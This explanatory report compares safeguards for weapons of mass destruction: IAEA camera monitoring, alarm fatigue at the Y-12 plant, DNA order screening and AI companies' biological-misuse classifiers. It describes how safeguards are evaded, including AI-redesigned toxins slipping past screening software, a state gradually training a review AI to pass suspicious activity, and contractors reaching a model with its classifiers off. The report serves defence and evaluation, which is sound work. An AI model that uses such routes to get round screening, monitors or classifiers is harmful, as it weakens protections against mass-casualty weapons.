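Once the device has signed the data, an adversary cannot substitute false records without detection. At least one installation therefore sends its data over the host country's network and stores them on the host's computers. Signing too late is expensive. At one plant, long cables carried unsigned data from the sensors to the electronics, and several hundred metres of protective conduit had to be added after construction. Signing also benefits the inspected state, because an unexplained error in unsigned data could bring an honest plant under suspicion.

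Somebody could still stage a scene for the camera, as in the ice pack example, so inspectors also rely on other measurements. Cameras cannot detect radiation, so the agency uses neutron and gamma-ray detectors as well (IAEA Bulletin, 2016). Inspectors then compare the images with the operations the plant has reported. Where the agency and the operator share equipment, the agency may withhold some of the data until the operator has declared what happened, so that the operator cannot fit the declaration to the record. According to an IAEA presentation, safeguards may be easier to defeat when operators can see the data directly or know exactly how the equipment performs.

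None of this can make a state hand over its data. Iran removed the agency's cameras from its Karaj site after an attack there in June 2021. It agreed in December to let the agency reinstall them, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera* reports that Iran had still not agreed to let inspectors watch the footage. One memory unit was missing, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said he had "doubts" about it.

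Iran suspected that hackers had used the cameras to help the attackers. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reports that Grossi called the idea absurd and said the cameras were tamper-proof. That is a stronger claim than Tolk and colleagues make for such equipment, since their cases are meant to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. Iran also demanded to inspect the new cameras before installation. The demand is fair from a state that fears spying, but an inspection gives the agency's assumed adversary a close look at the equipment.

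The cameras produce more images than inspectors can easily review. Existing software picks out images with movement for a person to examine. The IAEA expects the next generation of review software to be based on AI, and expects AI to help combine camera data with inspection records, state declarations and public information. This could give inspectors more time to examine unusual cases, and might reveal a mismatch between two sources that different people would otherwise review.

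The risk is that nobody looks at the images the program passes as normal. A program trained on footage of one plant would learn from what the operator chose to do in front of the camera, so a state might gradually train it to pass an activity that should raise questions. This is an inference from how classifiers learn, and no known case involves an inspector's camera. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reviewing a random sample of the images the program passed, without telling the operator which ones.

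### The break-in at Y-12

At Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, the alarms gave a true warning but the guards did not respond properly. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the uranium. The plant's planned security spending for that year was about $150 million.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer searched the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and didn't notice the protesters who had broken in, although the camera picked them up. Another silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Guards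 who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

Failed equipment made this worse. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Staff tested security devices only by checking that they sent a "feed", so they missed the failure of a feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the faults. An assessment two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, which did detect them.

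The inquiry treats nuisance alarms, which have harmless causes, as a likely contributor but not the sole cause. A senior official told the investigators that false alarms, along with the habit of sending guards to make up for broken equipment, may have made the guards complacent. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* reports that later investigations found staff had learned to ignore the sensors because of persistent false alarms, many caused by wildlife. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), Representative Jim Cooper spoke of "hundreds of false alarms a day", but the 2012 inquiry gives no such count.

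The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) later provided better figures. The plant had spent more than $50 million on a new alarm system but connected it to old sensors. The new system was more sensitive, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent when it came into use. From May 2012 to July 2014, they averaged more than 35 per cent of the alarms that operators handled each month. Most of that period followed the break-in, when the plant was already trying to reduce them, so the average is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on the night itself.

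Guards stop responding to alarms when almost all of them are false. Suppose a site has 200 false alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years. Only about one alarm in 730,000 is then real, and a guard who ignores every alarm will be right on nearly every shift. A more sensitive detector can make the problem worse if it also detects more deer. Ignoring alarms is the opposite of automation bias, and an attacker can benefit from it without forging a signal.

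### Tests for resistance to deception

A realistic test changes something in the physical world and tracks how the sensors, software and people respond. At Y-12, testers would have sent someone into the security zone instead of checking that there was a feed. For nuclear warning, they could put false data into one source, on equipment isolated from the live displays, and see whether the other sources disagree and whether the staff notice.

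The people being tested must not know what is coming. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a Y-12 guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. In 2004, the office had reported that two guards there may have compromised an earlier test by viewing its computer simulations beforehand.

Testers should know a great deal about the control, as a hostile intelligence service might. The IAEA provides a good model by assuming a hostile operator backed by a government. Hruby and Miller recommend rigorous tests with poisoned data and crafted inputs before any AI enters a nuclear weapon system, followed by continuous checks in service. In 2021, they judged that methods for this were at a very early stage.

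A program that rejected every warning would pass every test with false data, but it would also miss a real attack. Testers should therefore mix real signals with false ones and report how often the control accepts false signals and rejects real ones. They should also keep counting nuisance alarms after installation. The Department of Energy requires its sites to do this, but its Office of Inspector General found that Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state, was counting them for only one of its two alarm systems.

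Saltini and Pan want to quantify the overall risk using a method from nuclear power regulation. An event tree starts with a fault, such as an AI reporting a nonexistent threat, and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it. States would add up the results for all such faults and keep the risk of accidental launch below an agreed limit, perhaps one in ten million a year.

Suppose a false threat report appears once a year, the automatic cross-check misses one in 1,000, and the officers miss one in 100 of those that get past it. A false report would then reach the people preparing strike options about once in 100,000 years. But this assumes that the officers have their own evidence. If they see only what the cross-check has passed, a report that gets past the software will probably get past them too, and the figure could rise to nearly once in 1,000 years. A deliberate deceiver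 would look for this dependence and keep trying until something worked, so failure rates measured on random faults would understate the risk. Before anyone relied on such a calculation, testers would have to give the same false reports to the software and the officers and count how often both accept them.

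## How well automated screening of DNA orders holds up

Some DNA companies have let researchers try to fool the software that checks their orders, whereas outsiders cannot test a nuclear warning system by feeding it false data. The DNA tests provide some of the few published error rates for an automated control over weapons of mass destruction.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, whose order cells use as instructions for making proteins. A biologist who wants to study a protein can send a company a file containing the DNA sequence that encodes it and receive a vial of the DNA within days. DNA and its relative RNA are both nucleic acids, so the term for making either one in laws and papers is usually "nucleic acid synthesis".

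### Why the order is the place to check

A design for a harmful protein is only a file until somebody makes the DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes synthesis as the step that turns a sequence into a molecule able to multiply in a living system, which makes it a natural place for a safeguard. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) call it a "choke point" in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Unlike copying a file, which anyone can do, making DNA requires a synthesis machine, and for years most of those machines were in specialised facilities.

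The danger became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, which gene companies could use voluntarily. Many of the larger companies now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Members monitor an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). Because that figure measures DNA rather than companies, the remaining fifth could include many small providers.

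Benchtop synthesizers weaken the screening of DNA orders because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees the order unless the machine sends it for screening.

### From order to delivery

A customer sends the provider a sequence and details such as a name and institution. Software then looks for similar sequences in curated lists of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, and flags matches above a set threshold. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls this a rule-out test because it is meant to establish with high confidence that an order is harmless. In practice, it can rule out only known hazards and their close variants.

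Automated screening relies on a list of dangerous sequences that people have to compile. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* notes that government databases of dangerous agents are not organised by sequence, so the consortium has had to build a sequence database for its members to share. In 2025 it set up a separate body to work on the list with a wider group of experts. The people who edit the list decide which orders the screen stops, much as the people who issue a warhead's codes decide who can unlock it.

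The provider also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate, whether the customer is who they claim to be, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats these checks as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, but not as a substitute for checking the sequence.

If the software flags an order, a person reviews it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes, from a provider's side, how staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *CRC-Screen* (2026) adds that some providers ask the customer for a further written assurance, and some ask the customer's biosafety authority whether the laboratory has permission to work with the organism. Because people review only flagged orders, software alone usually clears a sequence as harmless.

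Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. He calls the current arrangement largely an honour system. He has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors, but he could still be right about the incentive.

### The test with AI-designed proteins

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would miss it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this with two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft reports that the redesigned sequences passed the existing filters.

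They then brought in RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid, which work on screening, and one researcher each from the University of Birmingham and IBBIS, an international biosecurity initiative. The group treated the finding like a newly discovered software security flaw, and had updates in use by the time it published its results in *Science* in October 2025.

For the full study, which took place entirely on computers, AI tools produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. heise online's *Study*, a German news report, says the researchers tested the designs on four commercial screening systems. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the systems flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. After the software update, they flagged about 97 per cent.

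The 97 per cent figure probably describes only the designs more likely to work like the original protein, not all 76,000, since Wittmann and colleagues claim the improvement for that group. Focusing on those designs is sensible, because a design that no longer works is no threat. But the researchers had to predict which designs would work and made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the designs, detected or missed, would have been harmful.

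The study therefore gives strong evidence that the software has a weakness, but much weaker evidence of a biological danger. The 3 per cent figure is also not the chance that a malicious order would succeed. That chance could be lower, because a design that passes screening may not work and the customer may still fail the other checks, or higher, because an adversary would not choose designs at random.

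A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated tools on much shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which was more than American guidance then recommended. The other two improved after upgrades. The study still calls for new kinds of screening, because all such tools depend on some resemblance to a known hazard. Baum and colleagues also expect advances in protein design to make their own system gradually less effective. Updates can keep screening effective for a while, but only if somebody keeps looking for new gaps and every provider installs the fixes.

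### Screening an order without reading it

Many customers regard their sequences as trade secrets and don't want to send them to an outside screening service. The service may not want to reveal its list of hazards, since the list could guide someone who wants to cause harm. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, checks sequences against the list without showing either side the other's data.

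The provider's software first cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. It converts each piece *s* into a number M(*s*) with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. That alone would not keep a short piece secret, because somebody could hash every possible piece and look for the same number. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key *k*, which neither the provider nor the database holds. In simplified form, the exchange works like this:

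1. The provider picks a random number *β*, calculates M(*s*)^*β*, and sends the result to a set of key servers. The random number hides the piece from them.
2. The key servers apply the secret key and send back M(*s*)^(*βk*).
3. The provider removes *β*, which leaves M(*s*)^*k*.
4. The provider sends this number to the database, which holds the hazards in the same transformed form and reports whether any of them match.

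The system hides the customer's order from the key servers and the key from the provider. No server holds the whole key. In the example that Baum and colleagues give, five servers each hold a share and any three can do the calculation, so the system keeps working if two go offline. To get the key, an intruder would have to break into three servers before the next regular key change.

The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A person at a company can overrule this result, but on a benchtop machine it is final, so a mistake locks out the user until somebody grants an exemption.

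Exemptions exist because many people who order dangerous sequences have good reasons. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine, for example, may need DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. The researcher selects the strains and sends a request to the institution's biosafety officer, who approves it with a certificate from a higher authority. The researcher then receives an exemption token, a signed digital file that lists the permitted sequences. To use the token, the researcher must prove their identity with a physical security key or a one-time passcode. When an exempt order goes through, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. Some AI companies now give vetted biologists wider access to their models on the same principle.

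An exemption moves the decision from the automated screen to the biosafety officer, who is probably better placed to make it because the officer knows the laboratory. But a researcher with a valid token and bad intentions will pass, and the notifications help only if somebody reads them. The officers' authority comes from a chain of certificates that begins with the SecureDNA Foundation, so anyone who gained control of the top of that chain could decide who is exempt everywhere.

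### What the security analysis found

In December 2025, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They looked at how it manages keys and certificates, how its parts identify themselves to each other, and how it limits queries and handles orders and exemptions. They worked out some of this from the source code because the written descriptions weren't detailed enough. They then used a program that searches for every essentially different way an exchange of messages can go when an adversary controls the network.

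The researchers found two weaknesses in the messages between computers, and none in the underlying cryptography. The first was one-way authentication. A provider could confirm that it was talking to SecureDNA's servers, but the servers could not be sure which provider was talking to them. This weakened the query limits that help keep the hazard list secret. The released software had this weakness, and the researchers built a working demonstration. They rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have needed to compromise a trusted part of the system or trick providers into trusting a false one, and SecureDNA's monitoring would probably have noticed the unusual traffic.

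The second weakness was potentially more serious. The software did not tie each answer from the database firmly enough to the question, so in principle a provider might have accepted the wrong answer and made a hazardous sequence or refused a harmless one. The deployed system did not allow the conditions for this error, but a later version might have.

Sherman and colleagues proposed fixing the first weakness by having both sides sign a fuller record of the exchange. SecureDNA adopted this fix in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code. The researchers recommended fixing the second weakness by binding every answer to its question. Version 1.1.0 also includes an optional mode that might do this, but they had not studied it.

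The analysis did not cover the biology, the mathematical proofs or the private monitoring software. Leaving out the software matters because the SecureDNA team described monitoring as its main defence against several kinds of abuse. Sherman and colleagues replied that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years. The Y-12 break-in is a fair example of this.

No version of the software can force a provider to screen orders, as both papers acknowledge. SecureDNA helps honest companies avoid mistakes, but only a law or a lock inside the synthesizer could stop others from filling unscreened orders.

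### One real alarm in a thousand

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when malicious orders are rare. Suppose providers receive 1,000,000 orders, of which 10 are malicious, and the screen catches 97 per cent of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless orders and about 10 malicious ones.

| | Orders | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
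| Malicious | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is 9.7 ÷ (9.7 + 10,000), or about one in 1,000.

If a reviewer can examine 20 flagged orders a day, reviewing these alarms will take 500 working days, and a malicious order will come up about once every ten weeks. The other flagged orders will come from people doing ordinary research. As with the guards at Y-12, a reviewer who ignored every alarm would nearly always be right, and here the speed would also please customers and managers.

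Reviewers' attention matters more than the last few percentage points of software accuracy. If the software flags 9.7 of every 10 malicious orders and reviewers recognise 90% of those, screening stops about 8.7. If boredom cuts the reviewers' rate to 50%, screening stops fewer than 5. Perfect software would flag only 0.3 more of every 10.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is close to what Baum and colleagues found when they ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real genes and shorter sequences from providers in the United States, Europe and China. SecureDNA flagged 0.91 per cent of the genes and denied 0.41 per cent. They estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial, which a modest staff could handle. These are the developers' own figures, and older methods may do much worse. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid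 screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard search tool, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. That test used a public protein database instead of customers' orders, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Baum and colleagues investigated the flagged genes and found that every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched, with no random errors. On this evidence, a typical false alarm involves a dangerous sequence ordered by a legitimate customer. Studying the sequence more closely will only confirm that it is dangerous, so the reviewer has to decide whether the laboratory should have it.

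Exemptions would help more than a better detector. If exemption tokens cleared nine in ten of the legitimate orders that the software flags, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and roughly one alarm in 100 would be real, assuming no malicious customer holds a token.

The true rate of malicious orders is probably far below ten in a million. At one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity policy at Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. His estimate can't include malicious orders that nobody recognised, and it leaves out people who never placed an order because they expected a check.

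### Who has to screen in late 2026

Sherman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no law or standard required anyone to screen DNA orders. The United States had come closest to requiring it. Under rules described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy from providers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

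The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

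It leaves many sellers and machines outside the rules:

| Seller or machine | Duty under the November 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Supplier selling to federally funded researchers | Must screen those orders |
| The same supplier selling to private customers | None, though the policy encourages screening |
| Supplier with only private customers | None |
| New benchtop machine for a federally funded laboratory | Must refuse unauthorised jobs |
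| Benchtop machine already in use | None; the policy encourages trade-ins and buybacks |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on *Science*'s coverage, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped create SecureDNA, also welcomes the policy but objects to its minimum length for screened sequences; SecureDNA screens sequences as short as 30 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the machines already in laboratories and about ways of altering pathogens without synthetic DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

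Only Congress can regulate the private market nationwide. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. California has also considered a bill, which Gammack fears would add to a patchwork of state rules.

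The bills have unusual support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. NTI also wants a law, and points out that a future administration could revise the November policy.

The position in Europe is less settled. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the United Kingdom and the European Union, like the United States and New Zealand, have put forward guidance and legislation for systematic screening. Guidance doesn't oblige providers to screen, and proposed legislation would do so only once it takes effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty,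 because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a foreign provider with no American customers would lack that incentive.

### Measures of real protection

The number of companies that have promised to screen DNA orders is a poor measure of how many dangerous orders they would stop. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by staff of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets four targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90 per cent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. It should be hard for a malicious customer to work out which providers might let an order through.

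The first two targets would leave a considerable gap. If 80 per cent of companies screen, and 90 per cent of those pass the test, then 72 per cent of all companies would catch the test sequence. A malicious customer who knew which companies were in the other 28 per cent could order from one of them, so the last target matters. But that target conflicts with openness. Buyers using a certification scheme need to know which suppliers qualify, and published test results would help regulators and honest customers but also expose the weakest providers. Testers could give named results to the regulator and publish only totals.

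The tests should also cover the whole process. NIST plans to test both screening software and suppliers, and the supplier tests will be more informative if they follow each order through to the reviewer's decision. If the software flags a test order and a tired reviewer releases it, the software passes its test even though the screening has failed. Regular test orders would also give reviewers something to find. In the example above, adding 100 flagged test orders to the 10,000 false alarms would mean that reviewers should refuse about one alarm in 90.

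Testers would also need to measure how screening harms legitimate customers, including how many of their orders providers wrongly refuse, how long reviews take and how quickly a laboratory can get an exemption. A provider that refused every flagged order might drive a vaccine laboratory to a supplier that screens orders less strictly.

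## How well safeguards in AI models hold up

A DNA screen checks a customer who already has a sequence and wants the molecule made. Safeguards in AI models apply earlier, while the person is still asking what to make and why the last attempt failed. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their models' help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and publish assessments of what the models could do without those restrictions.

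### The help that developers want to withhold

Much of the science behind weapons of mass destruction is in textbooks. Someone trying to make one is more likely to lack an experienced colleague who can combine that knowledge and correct mistakes. Developers worry that an AI model could take that colleague's place.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1, since it covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

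### From refusal to human review

Developers use several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. They first train the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers then check requests and answers in real time and can block them. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan adds slower, more powerful classifiers that look for attempts to get past the safeguards. Account checks determine which users may have an exemption. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also uses automated systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks.

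Users can sometimes get an answer even when a safeguard blocks their question. Anthropic's publicly released model Fable 5 has narrow classifiers that block help with known weapons and broader ones that restrict advanced biology. When a broad classifier flags a question, Anthropic's own apps pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user they have done so. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to take over.

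Monitoring has found some people attempting misuse. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the American broadcaster WDBO (2026), they included unnamed users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons, and a request for help in making a virus more harmful. These cases show that the threat is real, but not how many attempts the monitoring missed.

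### What the developers concluded about their models

| Model | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution | Outside experts found no significant help beyond existing resources |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, but a "much less clear" judgement than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

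OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model crossed that threshold. It reasoned that earlier models had come close and that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important. Seven experts who tried a version without refusals thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most. That version also made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in May 2025. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help in this way, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

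Anthropic's strongest evidence of CB-2 capability in June 2026 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

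Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company repeated the exercise with that model and five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The different result probably has more to do with the tiny samples than with the models. Neither exercise seems to have included teams working without AI, so it is unclear how far apart the groups would have been without it.

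Other results suggest that the models' abilities are limited. In June, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Testers found that both models offered few new ideas, produced over-optimistic plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. That sounds like significant help, so the model might have crossed the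 threshold under the earlier wording. To its credit, Anthropic added the broad biology classifiers anyway. But a company that writes its own threshold can change it, so outsiders have to check the wording as well as the company's conclusion about whether a model crossed it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that does not cause disease, and nobody taught them the methods.

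Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use the internet either without AI models or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure, which they had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so access to AI made no significant difference.

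The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about six times in a hundred. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so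 it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when analysing gene sequences.

The trial is a good check on the fears of 2025, because its participants were similar to the people the CB-1 threshold describes and were still in the laboratory when OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating. A model that turned most beginners into competent virologists would have produced a very different result. But the trial doesn't show that the precaution was wrong, because a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, and a small rise in a low success rate could still matter if many people tried. It is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which scored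 higher on Anthropic's biological tests than the 2025 models probably would have.

The study ran the models without their safety classifiers, so it measured how much help the classifiers would need to block but did not test how well they block it.

### Detection, wrongful refusals and cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 per cent in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about one extra refusal in every 260 conversations if the figure means percentage points. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

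The figure of 0.38 per cent for extra refusals is an average over every subject, and most users never ask about viruses. If one conversation in 100 concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell there, the classifiers would refuse 38 per cent of biology conversations. The true share is probably much lower, but the average alone can't show whether biologists are well served.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The newest ones judge the question and answer together. The version for everyday use starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. Heavier checks form a second stage, so the system doesn't have to run them on every harmless conversation. The paper rates this version best for robustness and the amount of computation needed, with acceptable refusal rates. It measures robustness by the number of serious weaknesses testers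 found per thousand attempts, which is a fair way to compare designs but doesn't give the probability that a determined attacker would fail.

Outside testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's biological classifiers during 2026, and Anthropic judges that its own automated testing found more substantial ones.

A separate classifier covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that looks after American warheads. The agency supplied signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic then wrote artificial test prompts, because it could not share its users' conversations and the agency could not share its secrets. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

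The score of zero false alarms is only weak reassurance, because the test may have included few harmless prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of making no mistakes on 80. Even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases, as they can in the screening of DNA orders.

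In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second program, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the staff had not written the prompts to test the classifier.

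### One model with two levels of access

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions, and researchers can access its biological abilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. As with the exemption tokens for DNA orders, protection then depends on whoever vets the applicant. Someone who stole a vetted researcher's account would also face fewer barriers than a member of the public.

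Staff and contractors can have even wider access. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by CB-1. The classifiers were off because of a setting meant for internal use, not because anyone had taken control of them. The same setting also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem.

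Anthropic later had another of its models search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is encouraging, though nobody can count the conversations the model missed. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar, unknown problems exist. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

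On the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. But an insider who wants an unprotected model will look for any route the controls leave open.

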